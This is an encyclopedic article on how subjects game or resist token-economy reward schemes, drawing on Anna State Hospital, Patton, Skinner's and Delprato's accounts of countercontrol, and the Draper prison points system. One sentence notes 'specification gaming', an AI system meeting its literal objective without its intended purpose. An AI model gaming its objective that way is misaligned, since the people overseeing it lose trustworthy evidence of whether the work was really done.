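# Gaming and countercontrol of reinforcement systems by their subjects

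## How reinforcement systems work and where subjects can interfere

A reinforcement system is any organised scheme that rewards or penalises people according to their recorded behaviour. School grading and sales commission are examples. Psychologists built a more deliberate kind in the 1960s, when American mental hospitals began to run token economies. Patients earned tokens for looking after themselves and working on the ward, and exchanged them for goods and privileges. People in such schemes often learn to collect the reward without doing what the designers wanted, and some resist the people in charge.

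The theory comes from operant conditioning, the study of how consequences change behaviour, which the American psychologist B. F. Skinner developed in the 1930s from experiments on animals. *Of Rights and Reinforcers* (Wexler, 1974) summarises its central claim for lawyers, which is that a behaviour becomes more frequent when desirable consequences follow it, and less frequent when those consequences stop or unpleasant ones replace them. Behaviourists call it reinforcement when a consequence makes the preceding behaviour more frequent, and they call the thing delivered a reinforcer. A contingency is the rule linking a behaviour to its consequence, such as "bed made, one token". Whether something is a reinforcer depends on its effect, whatever the person handing it out believes. Chocolate, for example, is a reinforcer only for someone who works harder to get it.

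People used reinforcement long before there was a theory of it. Prosser (1974), in *The Use of Variable Ratio Reinforcement in a Token Program*, mentions Erasmus, who in 1529 recommended cherries and cakes for children learning Latin and Greek, and the "mark system" that Maconochie used with convicts on Norfolk Island in the 1840s. Laboratory research on tokens began in the 1930s, when Wolfe and Cowles found that chimpanzees would learn a weight-lifting task with poker chips as the only reward, once they had learned to trade the chips for grapes.

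The controller sets and delivers the consequences, and the subject is the person whose behaviour the controller hopes to change. The controller wants some target behaviour but delivers consequences according to a measure, which is whatever somebody observed and wrote down. The target behaviour and the measure can differ, so success at changing measured behaviour does not by itself show control of the subject. A patient whose chart shows more work each week may be working more, or may have found an easier way to earn the entry or persuaded an attendant to be generous.

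### The ward at Anna State Hospital

The psychologists Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin started the token economy on a ward for about 45 women with chronic psychoses at Anna State Hospital in Illinois. By Prosser's account, the women's median age was about 50 and they had spent a median of about 16 years in hospital. Those years had left them apathetic and dependent. To reverse this, Ayllon and Azrin paid them tokens for self-care and for work assignments in the hospital. In *The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics*, Ayllon and Azrin (1965) described the paid behaviours as ones that a patient needed, or could use, to function in the hospital. Critics thought the hospital was mostly saving itself labour. Wexler leaves that question open, since even menial job training might do some good for a long-stay patient. People could disagree about the purpose of the target behaviour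 even before any patient had tried to cheat.

Patients who seem to want nothing are hard to reward. Ayllon and Azrin used the Premack principle, named after the psychologist David Premack, which holds that an activity people do often can serve as a reward for one they seldom do. They watched what the women did when left alone. Some hoarded belongings under their mattresses, out of reach of staff and other patients, so staff began to sell them the use of a locked cabinet. Others hid in odd corners for privacy, so they could now buy a portable screen for the bed or access to a bedroom with a door. Some kept going to see the social worker or the psychologist, so appointments were put on sale too. Patients could also buy supervised walks, access to the grounds, religious services, films, television, a personal chair, writing materials and goods from the commissary.

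These goods and privileges are the back-up reinforcers. Allen and Kupfer, in *Token Reinforcement*, define a token as an object or symbol that someone exchanges for goods or services. How strongly it motivates a patient depends on what it will buy. Its advantage is that an attendant can hand it over as soon as a patient finishes a job, whereas the film has to wait for film night. Ayllon and Azrin used tokens to bridge that delay, and they defined the behaviours that earned tokens objectively enough for ward attendants to run the scheme daily.

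A reward scheme doesn't work if patients can get the rewards without earning them. Wexler points out that such a scheme has to start from deprivation, and complains that many behaviour therapists left this out when they promoted their methods as non-punitive. At Anna, for example, a woman who had not earned enough for a bed screen went without one.

The scheme also did not directly address what the women thought or felt. Ayllon (1975), in *Behavior Modification in Institutional Settings*, lists defining behaviour "in performance rather than psychic terms" as the token economy's first feature. Ayllon illustrates the general approach with a child who does not want to go to school. The therapist sets aside the label "school phobia", records that attendance is low or zero, and judges the treatment by whether attendance reaches 90 or 100 per cent. This makes the treatment easy to check, but it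 also means that a child who attends every day and is still terrified counts as a success. Behaviour-only control means steering someone by consequences for observed behaviour, without access to the person's inner states. The choice of measure matters even within observable behaviour. Ayllon cites a hospital classroom for disturbed adolescents where tokens for productivity led to more work of lower quality.

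### Switching the contingency off and on

Patients who start working after a ward introduces tokens may be responding to new routines, extra attention from staff or novelty rather than to the tokens. Ayllon and Azrin therefore used a reversal, or ABA, design. They made tokens depend on work, removed that condition and then restored it with the same patients. If work falls when the condition is removed and rises when it is restored, explanations such as gradual recovery from illness become much less plausible, because they don't account for both changes.

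Ayllon and Azrin ran six experiments, which Prosser summarises. In the most telling one, staff handed out tokens before the day's work began, whether or not a patient then did any, and the women stopped turning up for their jobs. They could still earn and spend as before, except that their income no longer depended on working. Work inside the ward likewise fell almost to zero when pay no longer depended on it. In another experiment, staff withdrew the tokens and let patients have the back-up reinforcers free. Work dropped again, though ten of 36 patients carried on at a reduced level, possibly because they liked the contact with attendants. The number of tokens on offer also influenced which job patients chose, and they would take a less preferred job if it paid better. This held whether staff gave the instructions aloud or in writing. Performance recovered almost immediately when the contingency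 was restored.

This is strong evidence that consequences drove the work, but the ward also rewarded self-care, which hardly changed when the contingencies did. Prosser infers that the women had their own reasons for washing and dressing. Whatever the reason, without the off phase, staff who only counted clean patients would have credited the tokens with behaviour that did not depend on them.

Prosser also reports the psychologist Alan Kazdin's criticism that staff gave patients different instructions before each phase, so the rapid changes may partly reflect what the women had just heard. In an earlier experiment, Ayllon and Azrin wanted 18 patients to pick up all their cutlery before entering the cafeteria. Instructions alone got this done 40 to 70 per cent of the time, and adding extra food raised the figure to between 90 and 100 per cent. This suggests that telling people the rule can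 produce much of the change, at least at the start. It matters for gaming because a person who can change course on hearing a rule has understood it, and can also look for an easier way to meet it.

The reversals also limit what anyone can conclude about lasting change. Most of the patients stopped working when they lost nothing by stopping. Ayllon and Azrin claimed only that the procedures maintained the behaviour "for as long as the procedures were in effect".

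The results persuaded other hospitals. In one programme, Schaefer and Martin randomly assigned patients on the same ward either to receive tokens that depended on their behaviour or to a comparison group that also received tokens and praise. After three months, the first group had improved more, and nurses rated them less apathetic. According to Liberman (2000), in *The Token Economy*, 110 programmes eventually operated across the United States and Western Europe. They faded as hospitals discharged their long-stay patients. Liberman blames hostile professionals, the difficulty of keeping staff consistent, cost, and the lack of suitable rewards in the community, but does not list cheating by patients as a cause. The method is still common in schools, and *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) cites meta-analyses reporting large effects in classrooms. It also cites a review of 96 token-economy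 studies in which only 18 fully described their main procedures, so a reader would struggle to work out where subjects could have interfered in the other 78.

### The path of one reward

Allen and Kupfer divide a token system into linked rules for which behaviours earn a token, when tokens can be exchanged, and what they will buy. Under the first rule, for example, staff on a ward might give one token for a made bed. People have to carry out these rules, so subjects can interfere with the people as well as with the rules.

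When the patient acts, she could pull a blanket over the tangled sheets instead of making the bed, and it would look the same from the doorway. An attendant then observes, but no attendant can watch forty-odd patients all day, so a patient could follow the rule when one is nearby and ignore it otherwise.

Next, someone records whether the subject did what was required. A patient who knows that the attendant did not look could say the bed was made when it wasn't. Some schemes rely partly on the subject's word. In *The Effects of a DRO and Self-Monitoring Program on Prisoners* (2025), a study in an Italian prison, participants could earn one token a day for avoiding property destruction, aggression and self-injury, and each evening staff asked them whether they had done any of these things. The staff praised accurate answers, so they must have had some knowledge of their own about what the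 participants had done. Without such a check, participants could earn the token by lying.

After the work is recorded, the attendant gives the patient tokens. A patient could be so pleasant, or so troublesome, that the attendant gives her tokens without the work, or she could steal or buy tokens that someone else earned. Patients then exchange their tokens for goods such as cigarettes. If a patient gets cigarettes from a visitor instead, the tokens become a much weaker incentive for her.

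Finally, the controller looks at the results and revises the rules. Ayllon counts it as a strength of behaviour modification that its procedures are self-correcting, because the therapist restructures any procedure that evaluation shows to be ineffective. But the evaluation uses the same records. If patients have been making beds only for the attendant to see, the chart shows a success and the controller has no reason to change anything. Subjects can also anticipate revisions. On one early ward that Prosser describes, some patients worked so much that staff moved them to a variable ratio schedule, under which only some performances, in no predictable order, earn a token. A patient who expected this could work less to protect her rate of pay.

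### Gaming, countercontrol and non-response

Gaming means raising the measure or obtaining the reward without performing the target behaviour or achieving its intended purpose. Pulling a blanket over tangled sheets to earn a reward for making the bed is an example. The person doing it doesn't object to the scheme and wants the rewards to continue. Artificial intelligence researchers use the term "specification gaming" for something similar, where a system meets its objective as literally stated without achieving the intended purpose.

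Non-response differs from evasion because the subject does not care about the reward. In Wexler's account of the Anna programme, eight of the 44 patients (18 per cent) did not respond to the reinforcement procedure. Ayllon and Azrin suggested that these women were perhaps too apathetic to want anything on the price list. Atthowe and Krasner, who ran a token economy for sixty mostly schizophrenic men, found that tokens had no appreciable effect on a tenth of them, who had already been withdrawn and isolated. Prosser reports that age, IQ, diagnosis and length of stay did not limit the effectiveness of the Anna programme, so these factors would not have helped much to predict which eight patients would not respond.

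The eight patients did nothing often except eat and sleep. Under the Premack principle, food and beds were therefore the rewards to use, and Ayllon and Azrin suggested that future programmes might have to control access to both. Several did, including one at Patton State Hospital in California, which charged new patients one token for a meal and one for permission to go to bed.

When the scheme started, some of the Patton patients objected, telling the nurses that the state had an obligation to feed them and that keeping them out of the dining room was illegal. This is countercontrol, Skinner's term for action by a controlled person that escapes, weakens or punishes another person's control. It is directed at the controller and can succeed even if the subject collects no tokens. *Applied Behavior Analysis and the Imprisoned Adult Felon* (Milan, Wood and colleagues, 1974) draws on Skinner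 to argue that prisoners under threat of punishment resist, counterattack and deceive their guards, and it recommends a token economy partly to reduce reliance on such threats. The Patton protest suggests that a reward scheme can provoke the same reaction when meals are the reward.

An act can belong under more than one of these headings. A patient who charms an attendant into giving her tokens for an unmade bed has gamed the rule by changing the controller's behaviour. Indifference and refusal are harder to tell apart, because a patient who stays in bed all day has the same record whether she does not care about tokens or objects to having to earn them. Ayllon and Azrin took the eight women to be apathetic, and they may well have been right. The distinction matters because charging for meals might give an indifferent patient a reason to work, but a patient who is already refusing is likely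 to see it as one more thing to refuse.

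## Behaviourist accounts of countercontrol

The Patton patients who told nurses that the state had to feed them were exercising countercontrol, which Skinner had described years earlier. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he argued that people resort to it because they often dislike being controlled by others.

Skinner gave two reasons for people disliking control. Force, punishment and threats are unpleasant by definition. Gentler methods also become objectionable when the controller gains in the long run at the subject's expense, which Skinner thought was the usual case. Behaviourists call a condition aversive if people act to end or avoid it. When ending the condition makes that action more frequent, the process is negative reinforcement. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner (1971) gives the example of someone who moves out of a hot sun and is then more likely to seek shade the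 next time. People can also create aversive conditions for each other on purpose, as when a parent nags until a child does a chore or a blackmailer threatens exposure until the victim pays.

Skinner noticed that people get angrier at people who control them than at things that do. Someone who has to step off the pavement because of a fallen branch will probably just walk round it, but may swear at a group of idlers who force the same detour. His explanation is that anger has made people move in the past but has no effect on branches. In 1971 he accepted that inheritance may also play a part, because two animals that have lived together peacefully will attack each other if both receive painful shocks. If people mostly learn countercontrol from its success, those whose protests have always failed should protest less, however much they dislike their treatment.

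### Escape, revolt and passive resistance

In his 1953 book, Skinner describes three ways of resisting control. A subject can leave, like a boy who runs away from home or a soldier who deserts. A subject can attack the controller, for example by vandalising a school or voting a government out. Or a subject can stay but not do what the controller wants, which Skinner called passive resistance. Some later summaries reduce the list to attack and passive unresponsiveness.

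Skinner expected passive resistance mainly from people who had tried to escape or revolt and failed. For example, a child who can neither avoid nor defy its parents becomes stubborn, and an employee who cannot resign slows down at work. He thought that sulking, boredom and listlessness accompanied this resistance. His account suggests another reading of the eight women at Anna who did not respond to tokens. Years of useless protest could have produced their apathy, so a patient might be both apathetic and resisting. Testing this would require a record of what the women did in their first years in hospital and how staff reacted.

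All three responses can work because the controller's behaviour also depends on its consequences. A parent who nags and gets the chore done is more likely to nag again. If the child leaves or takes no notice, the nagging achieves nothing. Behaviour that stops producing results eventually becomes less frequent, which behaviourists call extinction. A child who shouts back or breaks something punishes the nagging by making its consequences unpleasant for the parent.

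This can take a long time, and controllers usually try harder first. In Skinner's examples, they lock up the escapee more securely, shoot the revolutionary and light a fire under the mule that ignores the whip. They also teach people that running away or striking is wrong, so that subjects feel guilty for wanting to. Skinner thought that more control might only multiply the controller's difficulties in the long run. In the meantime, a subject who resists may be much worse off than one who complies.

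### A child who stops answering

In 2002 the psychologist Dennis Delprato defined countercontrol functionally, by the causes and effects of the behaviour rather than by what it looks like. Under his definition, one person tries to control another by creating aversive conditions, and the other escapes or avoids them in a way that does not reinforce the controller's behaviour and may punish it. The requirement that the response not reinforce the controller's behaviour excludes ordinary obedience. A child who tidies her room to stop her parent's nagging has escaped it, but she has also rewarded her parent for nagging.

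Suppose a father nags his daughter to tidy her room, and this has worked for months. The nagging stops each time she tidies, so she gets quicker to tidy and he gets quicker to nag. One evening she keeps reading instead. He repeats himself more loudly, as people often try harder when something that used to work stops working, but she ignores him and he gives up after ten minutes. The quiet rewards her for ignoring him, while his nagging has gone unrewarded, so he should nag less if this keeps happening. Her behaviour therefore meets Delprato's definition of countercontrol.

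If he had started shouting instead and she had then tidied up, she would have rewarded him for shouting, and he would probably shout sooner the next time. If she had shouted back and he had left her alone, he would have rewarded her for shouting back. The psychologist Gerald Patterson described families in which parents and children get stuck in such coercive cycles. Skinner also mentions an extreme outcome, in which a child gets so much relief from ignoring a nagging parent that the child develops complete "functional" deafness.

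Watching a single evening is not enough to apply a functional definition, because a girl who is absorbed in her book, one who has an ear infection and one who is sick of nagging will all fail to answer. An observer would have to change the conditions to tell them apart. Offering the girl ice cream in an ordinary voice would show whether she could hear, and if she started answering again after a month without nagging, the nagging was probably the cause.

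### Whether gaming is countercontrol

Now suppose the daughter calls out that she has tidied when she hasn't. The nagging stops, so she has escaped it without doing the work. But her father thinks the nagging worked, and he will probably nag again tomorrow. Her lie does not meet Delprato's definition, because it rewards him for nagging.

Most successful gaming gives the controller a reason to continue the scheme. A patient in a token scheme who fakes a made bed, for example, improves the ward's chart. If staff find out, they may be annoyed enough to drop the scheme, and her behaviour would then look more like countercontrol. But a patient who wants to keep collecting tokens will try to hide the faking.

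Gaming may not involve anything aversive either. Tokens reinforce whatever behaviour earns them, so even a patient who doesn't resent the scheme should learn to cover her unmade bed if that earns a token, especially if it takes less effort than making it.

In *The Question of Control*, a chapter of *About Behaviorism* (1974), Skinner wrote that positive reinforcement, or control by rewards, "does not breed countercontrol". He observed that citizens may vote out a government that raises taxes, but they buy lottery tickets voluntarily and don't protest, although the government gets the money either way. This worried him, because people who feel free may not notice that somebody is exploiting them. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* he had called a system of slavery that never provokes revolt "the real threat". If Skinner is right, a controller who switches from threats to rewards should face less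 rebellion, but not necessarily less cheating, because rewards give people a reason to cheat even when they have nothing to rebel against.

Token economies are hard to place on either side of this contrast because, as Wexler pointed out, they start from deprivation. In 1953 Skinner advised anyone who controlled a child with candy to make sure that the child got little candy at other times. He did not call this punishment, but he did count refusing someone food or shelter previously given as punishment if the refusal depended on what the person had done. Whether a charge counts as punishment therefore depends partly on what the patient had before. A woman at Anna who could not pay for the use of a locked cabinet was no worse off than before staff began to sell it, but a patient at Patton who could not pay for dinner lost something that hospitals normally provide.

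Murray Sidman, who argued against punishment in *Coercion and Its Fallout* (1989), went further and also counted artificially imposed deprivation as coercion. That makes even the Anna cabinets a harder case, since the women wanted them partly because the hospital had left them nowhere safe to keep their things. Fonseca-Júnior, in *Dimensões Ético-Políticas do Conceito de Coerção* (2026), objects that Sidman's criticism of rewards is still too narrow, because employers and others can take advantage of shortages they did not create.

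Skinner recognised that it is hard to say when an offer becomes coercive. In the 1930s the American government paid farmers to grow less, since it could not constitutionally force them to. The Supreme Court first ruled that the power to withhold a benefit is a power to coerce, but later decided that treating temptation as coercion would plunge the law into endless difficulties. Skinner also asked whether prisoners who volunteer for dangerous drug experiments in return for better living conditions are really free, when the state imposed the conditions they want to improve. Their situation resembles that of the patients at Patton, where the hospital controlled the food and sold it.

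Subjects can also come to object to rewards they once welcomed. Skinner says that people quickly escape from or attack someone who pays them with a bad cheque or an unkept promise, and patients might well do the same if the ward shop ran out of goods. Seay and colleagues (1984) describe people who resisted when a controller thinned the reinforcement schedule, rewarding a smaller share of the same behaviour. Skinner's claim that rewards do not produce countercontrol is therefore too strong unless it is limited to rewards that people actually receive and whose terms do not get worse.

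The table applies Delprato's definition to several cases. Apart from the Patton protest, they are hypothetical.

| What the subject does | Is the controller using something aversive? | Does the response reward the controller? | Is it countercontrol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patton patients object to paying for meals | Yes | No | Yes |
| A patient fakes a made bed to pay for dinner, and nobody notices | Yes | Yes | No |
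| A patient fakes a made bed to pay for dinner, and staff find out and drop the charge | Yes | No | Yes |
| A patient fakes a made bed to buy chocolate that was never free | No | Yes, unless staff notice | No |
| A patient ignores the scheme because she wants nothing on the price list | No | No | No |

A looser definition of countercontrol includes any escape from someone's control, so it would also cover the patient who secretly fakes making her bed to get dinner. Fonseca-Júnior prefers a stricter definition, which reserves the word for action that changes a coercive arrangement and treats the rest as mere escape. The distinction matters in practice because a controller can at least learn from a protest that something is wrong, whereas undetected gaming makes the scheme look better than it is.

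### People who cannot push back

Skinner thought countercontrol made controllers behave well. *The Question of Control* attributes a teacher's kindness or a nurse's compassion to what happens to teachers and nurses who treat people badly, rather than to character, the usual explanation. Skinner said five groups were notoriously mistreated because they could not retaliate: young children, the old, prisoners, people with psychoses and people with intellectual disabilities. He expected little to improve for them unless outsiders supplied the countercontrol.

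He explained rights the same way, writing that to assert a right is to threaten action against those who infringe it. The Patton patients called the charge for meals illegal, which would worry a nurse only if someone outside the ward might enforce the law.

Skinner underestimated some of the people on his list. The Patton protesters, who were psychiatric patients, made a legal argument, and prisoners in START, a federal behaviour-modification programme of the 1970s, refused to take part and sued. But these cases also support his point about outside help, because a lawsuit relies on a court that has power over the controller.

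Skinner did not think countercontrol was enough. In *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, he wrote that it leads at best to "a kind of uneasy equilibrium". For example, a school may push its pupils until they are just short of playing truant, and an incentive scheme may settle a dispute between managers and workers for a while. Neither side has looked for the arrangement that would work best. His remedy was to design a culture deliberately, considering more than the immediate interests of the two sides. To prevent the misuse of power, he wanted people to examine the contingencies under which controllers act rather than the controllers themselves.

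The political theorist Peter Stillman objected that Skinner proposes no effective means of countercontrol, and that his planners could easily misperceive the world they were planning for. The objection is serious because it follows from Skinner's own argument. If nurses treat patients well only when somebody can make them regret treating patients badly, the same should be true of whoever designs the culture. Skinner can reply that the designers need the right contingencies too, but then somebody has to arrange those, and that person would also need to be subject to countercontrol. An independent complaints body would be a modest start on a ward, though it would depend on people outside the ward wanting it to work.

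In 1978 James Holland, a behaviourist who had written a textbook with Skinner, criticised most behaviour-modification programmes for arranging special contingencies in a special place while leaving alone the ones that had produced the behaviour. Behaviourists believe that contingencies produce behaviour, so they should expect lasting change only from altering those original contingencies. Holland complained that the programmes instead try to fix the alcoholic or the criminal without changing the social conditions that produce alcoholism and crime.

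Anna is a fair example, because the tokens treated the dependence that years in hospital had produced, but other long-stay patients could still become dependent in the same way. Ayllon and Azrin could reply that the women already there needed help sooner than anyone was likely to reform the hospital system. That justifies treating them, but it doesn't answer Holland's complaint about later patients.

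Holland's argument is more worrying when the problem behaviour is itself countercontrol. Suppose a prisoner shouts because guards humiliate him, and a programme rewards him for keeping quiet. If it works, the programme's records would show a success, even though the guards could go on humiliating him and would no longer have to put up with the shouting.

### Perceptions and rules

Skinner's account predicts resistance where control is aversive and where resistance has worked before. It explains less about why two people under the same scheme react differently, beyond their having different histories. Two later explanations give more weight to what the subject wants or has heard.

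In *Is Countercontrol the Key to Understanding Chronic Behavior Problems?*, Carey and Bourbon draw on William Powers's perceptual control theory. It holds that people act to keep what they perceive close to what they want to perceive, much as a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature. If something disturbs the perception, they act against the disturbance. Carey and Bourbon suggest that some children diagnosed with chronic behaviour disorder may be countercontrolling the adults who try to control them. If so, stricter control could make the behaviour worse.

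Under perceptual control theory, a reward can provoke resistance as easily as a threat can if earning it disturbs something the person is trying to keep as it is. Suppose staff at Patton had given a protesting patient a week's tokens for free. She would be expected to stop protesting if she objected to going hungry, since she could now pay for every meal, but to continue if she wanted to eat without asking permission. Skinner could explain continued protest by saying that asking permission is also aversive, but he would have had to learn that from her behaviour. An investigator using perceptual control theory would start by working out what she was trying to protect.

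The other explanation starts from people's ability to respond to consequences they have only heard about, which behaviour analysts call rule-governed behaviour. Steven Hayes and colleagues (1989) distinguished several kinds. Mask-wearing during a pandemic can illustrate them. Someone who wears a mask because officials demand it shows pliance, in which social consequences reward doing as one is told. Someone who wears it after learning that masks reduce infection shows tracking, in which the behaviour depends on whether the rule matches how the world works. Someone who starts wearing one after connecting it with care for vulnerable older people shows augmenting, in which words change how much a consequence matters.

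In counterpliance, the reverse of pliance, other people reward a person for doing the opposite of what a rule requires, as when friends admire a pupil for refusing to wear a mask. The pupil understands the rule and could follow it. Counterpliance overlaps with countercontrol but differs from it, because the friends' approval could sustain the refusal even if the pupil did not mind masks.

This explanation predicts that resistance will depend on who gives the rule and who is watching. People are less likely to follow a rule if they distrust the speaker, if the speaker cannot deliver the promised consequences, or if the rule conflicts with what they already believe. The charge for meals might therefore cause a protest if a disliked nurse announces it but not if a fellow patient does, even though the patients would be equally hungry. Laboratory research has found that people who are following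 a rule adjust less readily when the consequences change. Resistance could therefore outlast the policy that caused it if patients keep telling each other that the staff are against them.

The distinction between tracking and counterpliance is also useful for understanding gaming. A patient who notices that attendants only glance at beds from the doorway has learned how the rule works in practice, which is close to tracking, and she isn't trying to do the opposite of what staff want. To reduce counterpliance, researchers recommend plausible rules, appeals to what people already value, language that is less threatening to their freedom, and monitoring of whether people follow the rules. Of these, only monitoring would obviously help in the patient's case.

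### What experimenters have tested

Experimenters have done little to choose between these explanations. O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Countercontrol and Associated Challenges in Residential Treatment*, call the experimental analysis of countercontrol "long overdue", more than seventy years after Skinner described it. They expect countercontrol to be a particular problem in residential care, where the setting is restrictive by nature and a guardian may have consented to treatment on the resident's behalf.

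They also explain why countercontrol is hard to study. Residents resist mainly to get rid of something aversive, but approval from other residents can strengthen the same behaviour. A resident who swears at staff may want them to withdraw a demand, or may enjoy the other residents' approval. An experimenter could separate these motives by making the same demand with and without other residents present, and by varying whether swearing makes staff withdraw it. To meet Delprato's definition, the experimenter would also have to measure how the resistance affects staff. *Do Resident-Induced Motivating Operations for Staff Behavior Carryover to Other Residents?* (Morosohk, 2025) addresses part of that problem with an experiment in which people play staff in a juvenile institution. It examines whether dealing with one resident's problem behaviour affects how they treat the others.

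There is more experimental work on the side effects of punishment, and it weakens the contrast that Skinner and Sidman drew between punishment and reward. Sidman held that coercion inevitably produces countercontrol. According to Fonseca-Júnior, Fontes and Shahan (2021) reappraised Sidman's claims about the side effects of punishment and negative reinforcement and found that they hold much less generally than he thought, and that positive reinforcement can produce the same effects. For example, reward schedules induce aggression under some conditions.

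In an experiment reported in 1961, Azrin, who later ran the Anna ward with Ayllon, found that a light associated with a fixed-ratio schedule, which delivers a reward after a set number of responses, could become aversive, so that subjects responded to get away from it. This gives a controller reason to expect some resistance even from subjects who want the reward, particularly if they have to do a lot of work for each one. It doesn't show that rewards provoke as much resistance as punishments do.

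## Getting rewards without the required behaviour: theft, trade and forgery of tokens

A patient who steals a token can spend it at the ward shop without making her bed or pretending to have made it, because no one at the shop can tell who earned it. In a 1972 review of research on token economies, Kazdin and another psychologist, Richard Bootzin, called this circumvention of the contingencies, which means getting the back-up reinforcers without the behaviour that is supposed to earn them. They counted it among the main obstacles to running a token economy, along with poorly trained staff, patients who resisted the scheme and patients who did not respond to it.

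### Theft, trade, hoarding and forgery

As an example of theft, Kazdin and Bootzin cited a unit in a North Carolina institution where 12 delinquent residents with intellectual disabilities earned tokens. Lachenmeyer (1969), in *Systematic Socialization*, described the unit after working there for three months as an attendant and two as a research assistant. Lachenmeyer's main complaint was that much of what the residents did, and much of how attendants treated them, depended on contingencies that the programme did not control and that also operated in the rest of the institution. Burchard (1969), the psychologist who had set up the programme, replied in *Residential Behavior Modification Programs and the Problem of Uncontrolled Contingencies*. Burchard accepted most of the criticisms and described changes made in response, but thought Lachenmeyer's own solutions were easy and unrealistic.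 Lachenmeyer's observations were informal, but they are more credible because Burchard, who had the most reason to dispute them, largely agreed.

Theft breaks the link between the required behaviour and the reward for both the thief and the victim. The thief gets cigarettes for stealing, which should make him steal more, while the victim has worked for nothing and will probably work less. The victim may also learn to spend tokens as soon as he gets them, which prevents him from saving for anything expensive.

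Trade is less obviously a problem. Liberman reported in 1968 that one patient got goods from other patients in exchange for sex. Somebody had presumably earned the tokens that paid for those goods, and the other patients may even have worked harder to have more to trade. The total number of tokens earned on the ward could therefore stay high even if the scheme did not motivate that one patient to work. This matters a good deal if the work is supposed to be the patient's treatment, though hardly at all if the hospital only wants the work done. The trade would be worrying even if it had no effect on anyone's work, because a scheme that makes cigarettes scarce gives the patients who have them a means of exploiting the others.

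Patients on Atthowe and Krasner's ward at the Veterans Administration hospital in Palo Alto hoarded tokens. Someone with a large stock can stop working for as long as it lasts. Atthowe and Krasner responded by devaluing the tokens, so that saved tokens bought less. Clinicians' guides now suggest capping the number of tokens a person can hold or giving them an expiry date.

Hoarders have earned their tokens, so hoarding isn't gaming, and it is hard to distinguish from sensible saving. Atthowe (1981) recalled an actively delusional patient who had not left the hospital for 44 years when he earned enough tokens for an extended pass. Most people on the ward expected never to see him again. He travelled to Texas, found his old neighbourhood under concrete, slept in the Fort Worth bus depot and came back on time. Patients can't save for a pass like that if their tokens lose value quickly.

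Forgery is easiest when people can get the token somewhere else. A child whose chore chart takes gold stars may find the same stars in a shop, and pupils with a colour printer could copy their school's reward tickets. The usual advice is to mark the tokens or use something that is hard to buy. This advice shows that clinicians think forgery is possible, but we can't infer from it how often people forge tokens.

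Kazdin and Bootzin's examples likewise show that theft and trade happened, but not what share of the rewards patients got this way. Staff could have estimated this by recording how many tokens each patient earned and spent. A patient who started the week with none, earned 20 and spent 35 must have got 15 from somewhere else. The comparison would miss barter in goods, such as the trade Liberman reported, and the record-keeping would add to the work of attendants who already had a ward to run.

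### Personal accounts at Draper prison

Many people expected tokens to do worse in prisons than in hospitals. In 1973 an American advisory commission on criminal justice doubted tokens would suit a reformatory, because it thought offenders were more inclined than patients to manipulate such a scheme. Milan and colleagues had already run a token economy on a cellblock at Draper, a maximum-security prison in Alabama, from late 1970 to early 1972.

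Over 420 days, 56 men lived on the block, about 22 at a time. Three quarters were 25 or younger, and most of their convictions were for property crimes such as larceny and burglary. The first 33 were volunteers for a job-training project, and staff picked the rest at random from the prison population. A man who disliked the scheme could ask to move to another cellblock, which usually took three to five days and did not affect his release date. Those who stayed may therefore have minded the scheme less than other prisoners would.

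Milan and colleagues recorded points in chequebooks instead of handing out tokens, partly to prevent circumvention, which they called bootlegging. When a man completed a task, a staff member told him how many points to add to the balance in his chequebook and entered the same number on a master sheet. He spent points by writing a cheque. There were no tokens to steal, and he could not give his points to anyone else, whether as payment or under threat.

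Keeping two records also made forgery difficult. Staff worked out everyone's earnings from the master sheet, so a man gained nothing by adding 60 points to his own book. Each morning they posted a list of what every man had earned and spent the day before, so anyone whose cheque had been forged could have discovered it by reading the list. The list may also have helped bullies, since it showed the whole block who had enough points for cigarettes.

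Staff controlled the rewards closely too. To watch television, a man put a cheque for 60 points in a box at the door for each hour, and staff checked payment on irregular rounds. They fined non-payers 60 points, then made them leave or pay the normal price. A man who intended to stay paid 120 points if caught and nothing if not, so sneaking in saved him points on average if staff caught him less than half the time. Men paid one point a minute to visit the rest of the prison, and recorded their visits on a time clock. If someone left without clocking out, staff charged him from the last time they had evidence that he was on the block. They also charged 10 per cent interest a day on overdrawn accounts, and barred men who had them from the canteen and the paid rooms until they cleared the debt.

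When a man reported that he had finished a chore, a staff member went with him to check it before he earned any points. The sheets on a made bed had to be tucked in tightly all the way round, so he could not just throw a blanket over a tangle. Staff felt the dresser for dust and the man's face for stubble. If something fell short, they told him what was wrong and let him fix it.

An inspector could see that a bed was made, but not who had made it. A strong prisoner could have forced a weaker one to do it for him.

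### What the points were worth

On a typical morning, a man earned 60 points each for getting up on time, making his bed, tidying the area around it and looking neat. He earned another 120 for cleaning jobs on the block, for a daily total of 360. The table compares this total with some of the prices.

| Reward | Price in points | Share of a full day's chores |
|---|---|---|
| Cup of coffee | 50 | 14% |
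| One hour of television, pool or the lounge | 60 | 17% |
| One hour in the rest of the prison | 60 | 17% |
| Soft drink | 150 | 42% |
| Ham and cheese sandwich | 300 | 83% |
| Pack of cigarettes | 450 | 125% |

A smoker could not earn enough from chores alone to buy a pack a day. He could make up the missing 90 points by studying for about 45 minutes. Studying earned about two points a minute, awarded once he passed the test on a unit.

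These prices show why transferable points would have been a problem. If Draper had used poker chips, a man who bullied someone out of 450 points could have bought a pack of cigarettes and skipped a day and a quarter of chores. The accounts prevented that, but he could still wait for his victim to buy the cigarettes and then take them. The accounts better protected television and time off the block, which nobody could carry away.

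The accounts also did not prevent forced labour. A man would still have had to get up and shave himself, but he could have forced someone else to make his bed, tidy up and do his cleaning job, which together earned 240 of the 360 points.

### When the points were free

In their first experiment, Milan and colleagues measured how many of the four morning tasks the men completed under different rules. In some phases, the men had to complete a task to earn its points. In others, staff gave each man the full 240 points for the morning tasks whatever he had done. The phases without the requirement show what would happen if every prisoner found a way round it.

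The officer who supervised the block in the mornings insisted at the start that he could get better results if the researchers let him. They gave him nine days to use threats, curses and extra work, but not formal disciplinary reports. The men completed 64 per cent of the tasks during that time, compared with 66 per cent before and 69 per cent afterwards, and neither difference was statistically significant. Milan and colleagues accept that the full range of prison punishments might have worked as well as tokens, or better.

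The table gives the results in order. The first row combines the officer's nine days with the periods on either side.

| Rule for the morning tasks | Days | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No points, before the token economy | 25 | 65.8% |
| 60 points per task, free | 35 | 74.7% |
| 60 points per completed task | 28 | 86.0% |
| 90 points per completed task | 16 | 89.6% |
| 60 points per completed task | 19 | 93.6% |
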